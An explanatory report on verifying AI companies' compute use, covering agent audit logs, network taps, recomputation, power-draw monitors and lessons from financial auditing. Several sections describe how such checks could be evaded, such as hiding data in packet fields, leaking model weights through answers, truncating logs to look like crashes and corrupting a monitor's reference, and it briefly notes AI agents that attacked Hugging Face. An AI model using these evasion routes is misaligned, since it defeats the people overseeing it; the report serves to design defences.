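*Measuring AI R&D Automation* identifies categorising compute as the main difficulty in reporting it. The categories have become harder to separate. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a joint article with policy writers at Google DeepMind. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate artificial training data and to train models on other models' outputs. Much of that work is inference, so an auditor who saw only a model answering questions could not tell whether the answers were for an employee or for the next training run. The field that shows whether outputs feed into training is meant to distinguish these two uses.

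Research that improves both safety and capabilities is hard to classify. Dean and Larsen's rule counts all of it as capability research, so a company can't exempt a project from the cap by pointing to its safety benefits. But the rule also discourages some real safety work. If Alder trains a model to follow instructions more faithfully, the model becomes both safer and more useful. The whole project counts towards the cap, so Alder has a reason to do less of this work.

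Dean and Larsen concede that the capability category is hard to define precisely. They say the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with compute outside the category. The test is sensible, but an auditor would need much the same judgement to decide which gains are large.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that companies devote a minimum share of compute to safety research and publish the code and results by default. A company that used this share to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything, which is much easier than deciding what the research was for. The minimum would start at perhaps 5 per cent and rise to perhaps 25 per cent if the arrangement worked. However, companies might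 keep their best code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing to the shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless the safety research also advances capability. The boundary between safety and capability research therefore also matters to a government that fixes the shares early, because it is relying on the two being fairly separate.

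### Rented chips and work done elsewhere

AI companies rent many of their chips, so the auditor has a second set of books to consult. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies add up each customer's compute from allocation logs, billing records and usage data. They would report the totals twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. The calculation is:

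compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves, and it is the least certain term. At 40 per cent, 6,000 H100s running for two weeks perform the 2.9 × 10^24 operations in the table above. At 30 per cent, they perform 2.2 × 10^24. Counting GPU-hours avoids this uncertainty, but it treats a chip running at half speed the same as one running at full speed.

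If Alder left a rented cluster out of its inventory, the auditor could find it in the cloud company's bills. But the auditor would have to know which cloud companies to ask, and whether any of their other customers were renting on Alder's behalf. Comparing the records would also be awkward, because each half-yearly report would cover about 13 of Alder's fortnightly accounts.

Alder could also buy the results of another firm's computing. If an outside firm generates training data on its own chips and sells the data to Alder, those chips appear in neither Alder's inventory nor its rental bills. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies required to devote a minimum share of their compute to customers agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure state that the company does not rely on outside compute in this way. The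 statement couldn't prevent the practice, but an auditor or whistleblower would have a specific claim to disprove.

### Customers with zero data retention

Some customers have a zero-data-retention contract, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. For these customers, Dean and Larsen's log would contain no transcript of the request or of the safeguard program's work in screening it. It would still list the account, the model, the time, the chips and the token counts.

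These fields are enough to check quantities. Suppose Alder's model normally processes 2 million tokens per GPU-hour, and the log shows one such customer with 50,000 GPU-hours but only 20 billion tokens, a fifth of the expected 100 billion. The customer may have sent unusually slow requests, or Alder may have recorded other work under that account, and the auditor should ask which.

The purpose of the computing is much harder to establish. A law firm and a contractor doing research for Alder could have identical token counts, so the auditor would have to look at the customers and their contracts. If zero data retention covered a quarter of the compute Alder uses to serve customers, the auditor would have to rely on this indirect evidence for 1.6 million GPU-hours. That is close to the 2 million that a 6 per cent error could hide.

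These contracts make one part of the auditor's work easier, because if Alder keeps nothing, it cannot train on the conversations later. The auditor can then check that the conversations were deleted instead of tracing what happened to them. Dean and Larsen extend the exception to internal inference, where it is harder to justify. A company may need the exception when its staff handle a customer's protected data, but it has little reason to delete its own agents' other transcripts.

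### Activity logs for AI agents

The compute account might show that Alder's agents used 50,000 GPU-hours in two weeks, but it would not show that one of them had deleted a file or sent a payment. An activity log would record those actions. Developers currently log agents in their own formats. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. It is a draft submitted in March to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

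The draft is far from being a standard. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and its expiry date was 29 September 2026. It is useful mainly because it works out in detail what such a log might contain.

Each record has 11 mandatory fields. Four identify the record, the agent, its software version and the session, which is one continuous run of the agent. Four more give the time, the type of action, the details and the outcome. The types of action include calling a tool, making a decision, delegating work to another agent and referring a matter to a human. The ninth field gives a trust level, from L0 to L4, for how well the agent has proved its identity. The last two give the previous record's identifier and hash. Optional fields include the name of the model, any human intervention, the cost and a digital signature.

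To protect privacy, Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and uses hashes instead. In his example, an agent handles a £500 transfer. The log shows that the agent checked the recipient against a sanctions list, got a clear result and approved the transfer with a confidence of 0.97, but it does not include the text behind those steps. To read that text, an investigator needs the original data, which a company may keep in a separate system. The investigator can use the hash to confirm that the data are unaltered, but it is of little use if the company did not keep them.

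A common format would make large investigations easier, because investigators could search for every payment or deletion without reading whole transcripts. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, its AI tools had so much text to read that OpenAI had to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). But finding out why an agent did something still requires reading its reasoning, and Sharif's records contain at most a hash of that reasoning.

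Each record in the hash chain is protected by the one after it, so no later record would reveal a change to the last one. Sharif therefore recommends that each session end with a closing record containing a hash of the whole chain, and that companies store those hashes in a separate system. If an agent stops without a closing record, monitoring software should add one that reports a crash. A log with its end cut off can therefore look like the log of a crash, unless an outside party already holds the later hashes.

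When privacy law requires a company to erase a record, the company replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the time, the reason for the deletion and the original hash. An auditor can see that the company removed something but can't check whether the reason was genuine. Auditors also can't rely on timestamps alone if the agent controls its own clock, so Sharif suggests comparing them with timestamps from the outside services that the agent used.

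Sharif's rules allow no gaps in the chain, but the hashes cannot reveal an action that the software never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proved this for signed logs in general. Whole sessions can also go missing, because each session has its own chain. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, its log should point to the second agent's session, so there is a broken link if that session is missing. There is no broken link if the missing session is one that no other log points to.

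The compute account could help detect unlogged activity, because an agent uses tokens whether or not it writes a log. If Alder's internal inference records show 9 billion tokens for a group of agents and their activity logs account for only 7 billion, some activity is missing from the logs. Sharif's format would need a small change to make this comparison routine, since it includes token counts only as an optional part of the cost estimate.

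## Checking declared work against network traffic and power use

Comparing Alder's token counts with its agents' activity logs can reveal missing entries, but Alder's own software produces both. A verifier who does not trust that software needs evidence from outside it. Researchers have concentrated on two physical sources, the data on the cables leaving the building and the electric current the chips draw. Alder would still declare its work, and the verifier would check the declaration against the data and the current.

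### Following one request through the system

Cankaya's system overview, a working draft from the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a complete chain of checks that so far exists only as a design.

Suppose a customer sends Alder a question. It travels over a cable into a group of a few hundred chips, and the answer returns the same way. A tap on the cable copies all traffic, including engineers' remote sessions and file transfers. It then cuts the copied stream into blocks and computes a hash of each one. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends the same light down two fibres, so Alder receives an identical copy of whatever the verifier gets. Alder recomputes the hashes from its own data and can confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

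Alder also writes a manifest, which lists the job behind each run of hashes. If the verifier's random sample later includes a hash from 14:02, Alder must supply the data, the model and the settings to a sealed facility inside its own data centre. The facility, which could be as small as three racks of servers, contains three separate sets of computers, one trusted by Alder, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set rebuilds the customer's request from the blocks, runs the model again and compares the result with the recorded answer. A verdict leaves the facility only if all three sets agree.

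The chips that rerun the model do not have to be trustworthy. A small, simple device sends them the question but not the answer that Alder recorded, and it compares the two answers itself, so a tampered chip cannot fake a match.

Recomputation works only if an honest rerun gives the same answer. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and, occasionally, a word of the output. Cankaya would therefore have the operator record the type of chip, the exact model, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment during inference. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can then reproduce the rounding exactly. The software is a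 prototype, which Cankaya says has worked on a model with 4 billion parameters but is not yet optimised for speed.

The design also requires someone to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, inspect the taps' cabling, and monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals. Alder must be able to account for nearly all the traffic that leaves its chips. Cankaya asks readers how feasible this is, since much of that traffic is unrelated to training or answering requests.

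Zero data retention also conflicts with these checks, because a missing record counts as a failed check and Alder cannot supply a conversation it has deleted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that storing users' data raises confidentiality concerns and suggests several ways to reduce them, but customers who pay for deletion may not accept any of these. If Alder exempted these customers, the verifier could not recompute their requests.

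### How many records to check

If checking a false record always exposes it, the chance that *k* random checks catch at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the fraction of records that are false.

| False records (*f*) | Records checked (*k*) | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

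If a fraction *f* of the records are false, the verifier needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. If all the records stood for equal amounts of compute, 0.1 per cent of them would cover 33,600 of the 33.6 million GPU-hours in Alder's two-week account, or the work of 100 chips. An error of 6 per cent could hide 60 times as much.

But some records cover far more compute than others. Alder might have 10 million records, of which 100 are false but cover 5 per cent of its GPU-hours. A verifier who gave every record the same chance of being picked would need about 300,000 checks, but only about 60 if each record's chance were proportional to its GPU-hours. This method relies on the GPU-hours that Alder declares for each job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an operator may exaggerate the compute behind declared work, which would leave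 room for undeclared work.

Honest records can also fail a check because of a technical fault. Suppose one in a thousand does. Over 300 checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26 per cent. Over 3,000 checks it is 95 per cent, and the verifier should expect about three false alarms. If Alder had also falsified 0.1 per cent of its records, those 3,000 checks would produce about six failures, three of them from falsified records, and the verifier could not at first tell which three.

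Running the check again would help with some mismatches, because a fault in the sealed facility will probably not recur. But if one of Alder's chips made an error while answering the customer, every rerun will disagree with the record. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. He wants the two sides to test the system beforehand, learn which faults are common, and agree on how an investigation would proceed. His draft does not cover what the investigation would consist of.

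A reader of Cankaya's online draft objected that the false-alarm rate limits what any such procedure can establish. Running more checks would partly solve this problem. Over 30,000 checks, honest faults alone would cause about 30 failures, give or take five or six, so 60 failures would be strong evidence of another cause. But the verifier would have to know the rate of honest faults in advance, and an operator who planned to cheat would benefit from making that rate look high.

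Sampling is meant mainly to deter violations. Cankaya assumes that a government breaking an agreement wants to stay hidden, so it has to escape every check. A moderate chance of detection may then be enough to deter it, if the consequences of getting caught are serious. For an ordinary company, the consequences would depend on the penalties in law or in its contracts.

### The Secure Gateway Device

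Recomputation covers the content of messages, but an operator could also hide information in the packets that carry them, using technical fields such as port numbers or the timing of each packet. The Secure Gateway Device, a boundary device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues, would prevent most of this by overwriting the fields that can be set freely with random numbers and releasing packets on a fixed schedule. If one side alone chose the random numbers, it could hide messages in them, so both sides contribute. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

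The device is still a design, and nobody has yet built a cleaning device for two parties who distrust each other. The group's simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical boundary link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built machines that clean packet headers at the full 100 gigabits, and ordinary network taps are in daily use. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 programmable devices to copy and timestamp its traffic.

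Cankaya and colleagues also estimate that, for 100,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of data a year, and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token leaves in its own 200-byte package, with its own hash, and that nobody compresses the data.

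This depends on the device sitting on the only route out of the building. The group leaves the rest of the building's security, including radio signals and signals along the power lines, to others.

### Putting a limit on what could leak

If the verifier tolerates small differences between a recorded answer and the rerun, the answers could carry hidden information. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a way to measure how much. All traffic from a group of isolated chips passes through a device that records hashes of it. From time to time, the verifier picks an output at random, and the operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

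A token that the rerun predicts with certainty can carry no hidden information, while a choice between two equally likely tokens could carry one bit. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on how much information from the results of undeclared work could have been sent out in the answers. A small rounding difference adds only a little to this total, so it need not count as a failed check.

The ICML paper describes three ways to rerun the work confidentially. The operator could rerun it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier could rerun it inside an enclosure that the operator controls. The third option is for the operator to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. The paper offers an architecture and a plan for a prototype.

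Zero-knowledge proofs are slow, but proving only a sample of the work keeps the computing time manageable. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would occupy 28 A100s for a day. Larger models would take longer, and these proofs cannot yet reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

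*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of leak, with the aim of catching someone who steals a model by hiding its weights in ordinary answers. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that recomputation leaves about 0.1 bits per token unexplained, out of a theoretical maximum of about 17. That slows the leak more than 200-fold. But a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity produces so many tokens that about 40 megabits a second could still escape, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reproducing the rounding exactly would remove most of the remaining leak, if it works on the largest models at a reasonable speed.

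Capping how much data can leak out of the building does not cap the computing done inside it, since forbidden work might need to send out only a very short result. Profiting from a forbidden model would be harder, because if Alder used it to answer customers, the answers would not match those of the declared model.

### Taps at the boundary and inside the building

Boundary taps are cheap compared with the data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya starts from a unit of 256 chips with less than 1 gigabit a second of customer traffic. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second. He then allows for 100 times as much, in case other traffic is heavier than he thinks. About 150 programmable processors and 300 optical transceivers could handle that traffic and would cost $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, the data centre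 he uses for comparison, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01 per cent.

These figures cover only materials, and the 0.01 per cent covers only the taps. The hard drives in the storage estimate would cost about 25 times as much as the taps, for half as many chips, and Alder would also have to pay for guards, engineers and the sealed facility. The cost of the whole verification system could still be a small share of the data centre's cost.

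Internal traffic is harder to tap. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links to storage would add about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent to the cost of the data centre, and tapping the optical links between chips would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. The chips exchange too much data to store, so the verifier would have to take random samples. The chips also wait for one another's results, so any device that delays the signal slows the whole job. Within a rack, the signals often run over copper, and a passive splitter cannot copy them. A copper tap would need the cooperation of a chip or switch manufacturer and at least a year of preparation.

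Where internal taps are placed also matters. Google links more than 9,000 of its chips into a single pod, and Cankaya notes that an entire leading training run could finish inside one without sending traffic through a tap between pods. He expects more and more traffic to stay within such groups, which makes taps at the boundary and on the storage links relatively more important.

Cankaya's system overview suggests memory challenges as another source of evidence. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for random pieces of it within a time limit. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, its memory had no room for anything else. The time limit matters because local memory responds in about 100 billionths of a second, while fetching the data from another machine takes 10 to 20 times as long. Filling the working memory of a whole pod would take tens of minutes,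 so Alder would lose some time on its chips. There have been early experiments, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one machine's memory from its neighbour's.

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports how fast a server with 32 processor cores can hash traffic on a 400-gigabit link, a common speed between racks in AI data centres. Two hash functions kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none kept up with packets of 64 bytes, the smallest size, which a full link could deliver at about 595 million a second. Amodo also tried a cheaper network processor, but it levelled off at 162 gigabits a second. One large server per link is manageable at the boundary, but Amodo doubts that it would be acceptable for schemes with more than 10,000 links, which probably need specialised chips.

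The two fastest functions in these tests also use a secret key. That helps the verifier, because nobody without the key can forge a hash. But in Cankaya's design, Alder recomputes every hash to check that the tap has leaked nothing, so it would need the key. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only with the largest packets, of 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could run a standard keyless function at 400 gigabits a second. Amodo has not yet tested such a chip.

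### Limiting the traffic between machines

A simpler approach is to measure how much data passes between machines and ignore its content. When many machines train one model, they have to exchange corrections after each step to keep their copies of the model identical. The copies don't need to communicate when they are answering customers, which is called inference. A verifier could therefore cap the traffic at a level that allows inference but makes large training runs impractically slow.

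Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype under MIRI's supervision, with two machines of two A100 chips each. They measured the traffic between the machines:

| Workload | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|
| Answering text requests | About 10 kilobytes a second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Training with a method that communicates rarely | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second |
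| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 gigabytes a second |

Network traffic differs by a factor of about 100,000 between text inference and ordinary training. A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated all the training runs from all the inference, though image generation came close to it. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the limit, so a real scheme would need an exception for that.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a company would need only a couple of person-weeks to install basic monitors, which protect privacy by recording only quantities of data. But the prototype's monitors run on the operator's own machines, and its makers call it "trivially spoofable". The prototype also cannot distinguish one model's inference from another's, and its four chips do not represent a data centre well.

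Changes in training pose a deeper problem. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay based on about a week's research, argues that such limits might do little against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Much of that work is generating the attempts, which is inference and needs little communication. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also list reinforcement learning as a weakness and did not test it. Developers now spend a large part of their training compute on reinforcement learning, so a limit on traffic would work better against the training that dominated a few years ago than against current training.

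### Measuring the current

A chip's electricity use roughly limits how much computing it can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, 2026) derives an upper bound on the hidden computing that a given power record allows. The bound is loose by itself, but it tightens sharply if the verifier can rerun the declared work to learn how much power it should have needed.

The pattern of the current can reveal more than the total. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) used a sensor clamped around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip to record 23.4 hours of current. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, both undisguised and disguised in five ways.

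Programs in earlier studies learned from examples of both training and permitted work. They were 97 to 98 per cent accurate, but did much worse against some disguises that were not in those examples. Kimpson's program learned only what the declared work looked like. It divided the recording into five-second windows, flagged any that looked different from the declared work, and raised an alarm when it had flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

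In recordings Kimpson had made while developing the method, the program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training that alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

If each of 100,000 chips produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, there would be about 11,000 an hour, or 270,000 a day, too many for any inspectorate to investigate one by one. This estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast because it is based on a single alarm on one chip. If false alarms occur at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 290 to about 63,000 an hour.

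Even this range is too optimistic for a working data centre, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. The one alarm came during that idle time. The chip generated answers for only 28.5 minutes, and there were no alarms in that period. Kimpson calculates that the alarm rate during such work could still be as high as 6.3 an hour, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 busy chips. The test day did not include reading prompts as a separate task. Many more hours of recording, on many chips doing ordinary work, would narrow these ranges considerably.

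A verifier could look for clusters of alarms instead of treating each alarm separately. At 11,000 an hour, false alarms would arrive at about three a second, scattered over the data centre, while a training run that started on 5,000 chips would set off thousands within seconds. This method works only if false alarms on different chips are independent, which a test of one chip cannot show. For example, a software update that changed every chip's current at once would also produce a cluster.

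The recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference, are a more serious weakness. When he left a type of declared work out of the reference, the alarm was on almost the whole time that work ran, which a verifier would soon notice. But when the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold included work that the program had not learned, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Training mixed into the reference can have the same effect. Kimpson concludes that the verifier should witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with known examples close to what an operator might hide.

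An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the experiment, ordinary scientific calculations set it off as reliably as training. Alder would therefore need to declare every kind of work and record a new reference whenever a new model or program changed the pattern. AI companies often change both, and Kimpson did not test how much effort this would take. The experiment is good evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace in the current one chip draws, but weak evidence about monitoring a data centre.

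### Chip attestation and the six layers

A chip that supports attestation holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of the software it has loaded. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Attestation is already in commercial use, for example to assure cloud customers that a rented machine is running the software they expect. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest using it to make their traffic monitors harder to falsify.

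Attestation, a signed statement about software, requires the verifier to trust the manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip on its way to the data centre. Cankaya considers such trust unrealistic between hostile governments. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. A national regulator checking companies in its own country could reasonably accept more risk, and attestation would let it do without much of the equipment in Cankaya's design. But attestation does not show what the company used the software for.

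*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, so that the scheme can still work if one fails. One layer is security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, namely network taps and sensors that measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on people, for example whistleblowers who report through protected channels. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and they all failed independently, at least one would detect it 98 per cent of the time.

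The layers share some weaknesses. The taps and the current sensors both depend on the guards who keep Alder's staff from tampering with them. Still, one layer can detect what another misses. If Alder ran an undeclared job and kept the results in the building, a boundary tap might record nothing unusual, but the current could differ from the declared pattern. If the current sensor had a faulty reference, an engineer who had worked on the job could still report it.

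### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps and sensors work only where someone has installed them, so they would reveal nothing about 2,000 chips that Alder secretly rented abroad. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing sites from the scope of their device. Attestation has the same limit, since a verifier cannot check a chip it does not know about.

Boundary traffic might provide a clue if the hidden chips exchanged data with Alder's data centre. A model or dataset sent abroad would pass through the tap, and Alder would have to explain it if the verifier picked that record. But companies have good reasons to move data between sites. Another reader of Cankaya's draft asked whether the system would require a ban on training across several data centres, because data leaving one of them could be going to unmonitored computers. The reader suggested a less drastic rule, under which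 every authorised site has taps and each hash leaving one site must match a hash arriving at another.

That rule would cover transfers between declared sites but would not reveal an undeclared site with its own staff, data and connections. Before installing a tap there, a verifier would have to find the site through other evidence, such as chip sales, cloud bills, electricity use or an employee's report.

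## What financial auditing and market records show

Financial regulators have long had to look for activity left out of the books. In the United States, outside auditors check public companies' accounts, and stockbrokers must keep their orders and business messages in a form that nobody can alter undetected. A central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), records each order for shares or options as it moves from firm to firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, oversees all of this.

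| | Company audit | Broker records | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the records show | Money received, spent, owned and owed | Orders, trades, accounts and business messages | Each order's path, from arrival to trade or cancellation |
| Who holds them | The company | The broker | A central processor working for the exchanges |
| Who may see them | The auditor; the public sees the finished accounts | The SEC and the brokers' self-regulatory body | The SEC and the exchanges' regulatory staff |
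| Who pays | The company | The broker | Exchanges and brokers |

### Enron, WorldCom and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001. It had kept large debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and when it included some of them, its reported profits since 1997 fell by nearly $600 million. Six months later WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investment, which made it look profitable. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had audited both companies. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

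The two frauds correspond to the two tasks Lifland sets for a compute auditor. Enron's partnerships resemble chips that Alder leaves out of its inventory, and WorldCom's mislabeled costs resemble capability research that Alder records as other research. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the false labels by tracing payments, which they could do because the company's books recorded them.

Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice, and it had to stop auditing public companies, as CFO Brew's *In 2002, SOX changed financial reporting forever* (2025) recounts. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had not told the jury that it could convict only if Andersen knew it was doing wrong. By then the firm had almost ceased to exist. The case shows how hard it can be to punish the destruction of records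 when guilt depends on what the accused knew or intended.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made top managers answerable for the accounts, tightened the rules on auditors' independence and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate auditors. Auditors must now keep their working papers for seven years. The client still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor checks, now does the hiring.

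The Act also requires many companies to have an outside auditor test their internal controls, the routines that prevent errors and fraud. A typical control is a rule that two people must approve any large payment. If the control works, the auditor needs to examine fewer payments. Alder's scheduling software could have a similar control that blocks any job without a named owner and a stated purpose. An auditor could test it by trying to start a job that lacks them.

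These tests are the most disputed part of the Act. Cunningham (2025) told a House subcommittee that the Act had been a prompt and effective response to the scandals but had become a costly system that too often puts process before performance. The cost is hard to establish. GAO, the investigative office of Congress, used audit fees as a stand-in, but its sample was too limited to generalise from. The SEC has proposed exempting more companies from the tests. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* objects that the exemptions may be too broad, but the centre represents auditors, who earn fees from the tests.

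### Inspecting the auditors

PCAOB inspectors choose some of an accounting firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and read the working papers. They visit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. They mainly check whether the auditor collected enough evidence to support its opinion. PCAOB staff found that the auditor had not done so in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024.

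The fall in deficiency rates is weak evidence that audits improved, because inspectors do not choose audits at random and might have picked easier ones. The profession also lacks an agreed measure of success. *In the Arena*, a speech on the PCAOB's website, says audit quality still needs a definition. Even so, one board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that if rising deficiency rates had justified a bigger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one.

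Better evidence comes from companies that are listed in the United States but have auditors abroad. Some foreign governments let PCAOB inspectors in and others kept them out. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in the two groups of countries. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients with fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that kept inspectors out may differ in other ways, but this kind of comparison can separate the effect of inspection from a general trend.

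Inspectors can also lose the advantage of surprise. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. They then altered the working papers. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle this and a separate charge of cheating in training exams. Commitments like those in Cankaya's design would have exposed the altered papers, though they would not have kept the lists confidential.

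The PCAOB entered 2026 in a weak position. The House of Representatives had considered abolishing it in 2025, and six former board members warned that this would significantly harm US financial markets, according to Ho's *Former Board Members Speak out Against Legislative Effort to Eliminate PCAOB*. The Senate dropped the measure. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026) reports that in January the SEC appointed four of the board's five members, including a chairman who had been a partner at Ernst & Young. The SEC also approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. Public companies pay $280.3 million of this and brokers $25.7 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). The inspections budget was cut by $6 million and the enforcement budget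 by $4 million, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *‘A New Day at the PCAOB’*.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation and with standards approved by the government. The PCAOB's history suggests that such a body can improve audits, but that its budget and membership will depend on whoever holds office once the scandal that created it has faded.

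### Broker messages and Rule 17a-4

The SEC uses brokers' records mainly as evidence in later investigations. The law lets the SEC decide which records brokers must make, how long they must keep them and which copies they must hand over, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep most records for three or six years, and business messages for three.

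From 1997 the rule allowed electronic storage only if nobody could rewrite or erase the files. In October 2022 the SEC gave brokers the option of using a system that permits changes, provided it keeps a time-stamped record of every change and deletion, identifies who made each one and can restore the original. If a clerk changed an order from 3,000 shares to 300, an investigator would see both figures and who made the change. The hash chain in Alder's case could reveal that something in the log had changed, but not that the entry had been 3,000 chips before Alder made it 300.

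Before the same amendment, brokers with electronic records needed a third party who had access to the files and promised to give them to the SEC if the broker would not. Since 2022, one of the broker's own senior executives can make that promise instead. The change saves money and avoids giving another firm access to confidential files, but it also removes an outsider who could produce the records against the broker's wishes.

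Neither kind of storage can preserve a message that never enters the system. In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because its staff, including managing directors, had discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email for years, and the firm had kept none of those messages. According to the SEC's order, the firm had meanwhile answered document requests in other investigations without them. In September 2022, 15 more brokers and an affiliated investment adviser agreed to pay a combined $1.1 billion for similar failures.

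Failing to keep the records was itself the violation, so the SEC did not have to prove that any message concealed a fraud or that anyone meant to obstruct an investigation. Such a rule avoids the difficulty of proving intent that arose in the Andersen prosecution. It also removes much of the benefit of hiding evidence, because the firm is penalized whether or not the evidence was damaging.

A similar rule for AI would help with omissions that hash chains cannot detect. Under a duty to log everything, a regulator could fine Alder for the 2 billion tokens missing from its agents' logs without finding out what the agents did with them. The regulator would still have to discover the gap, which could be harder than in the brokers' cases because an agent's actions may leave no second copy. The brokers' cases depended on messages that survived on people's phones, which the firms themselves collected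 from a sample of staff.

The approach can also punish trivial lapses, and even a careful firm cannot control every private phone. In September 2024, two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, urged the agency to reconsider how it handled these cases. Full logging should be easier for AI companies in one respect, because an agent works only through the software the company gives it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used a computing environment that somebody else had rented, much as a banker might use a borrowed phone.

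### Following an order across markets

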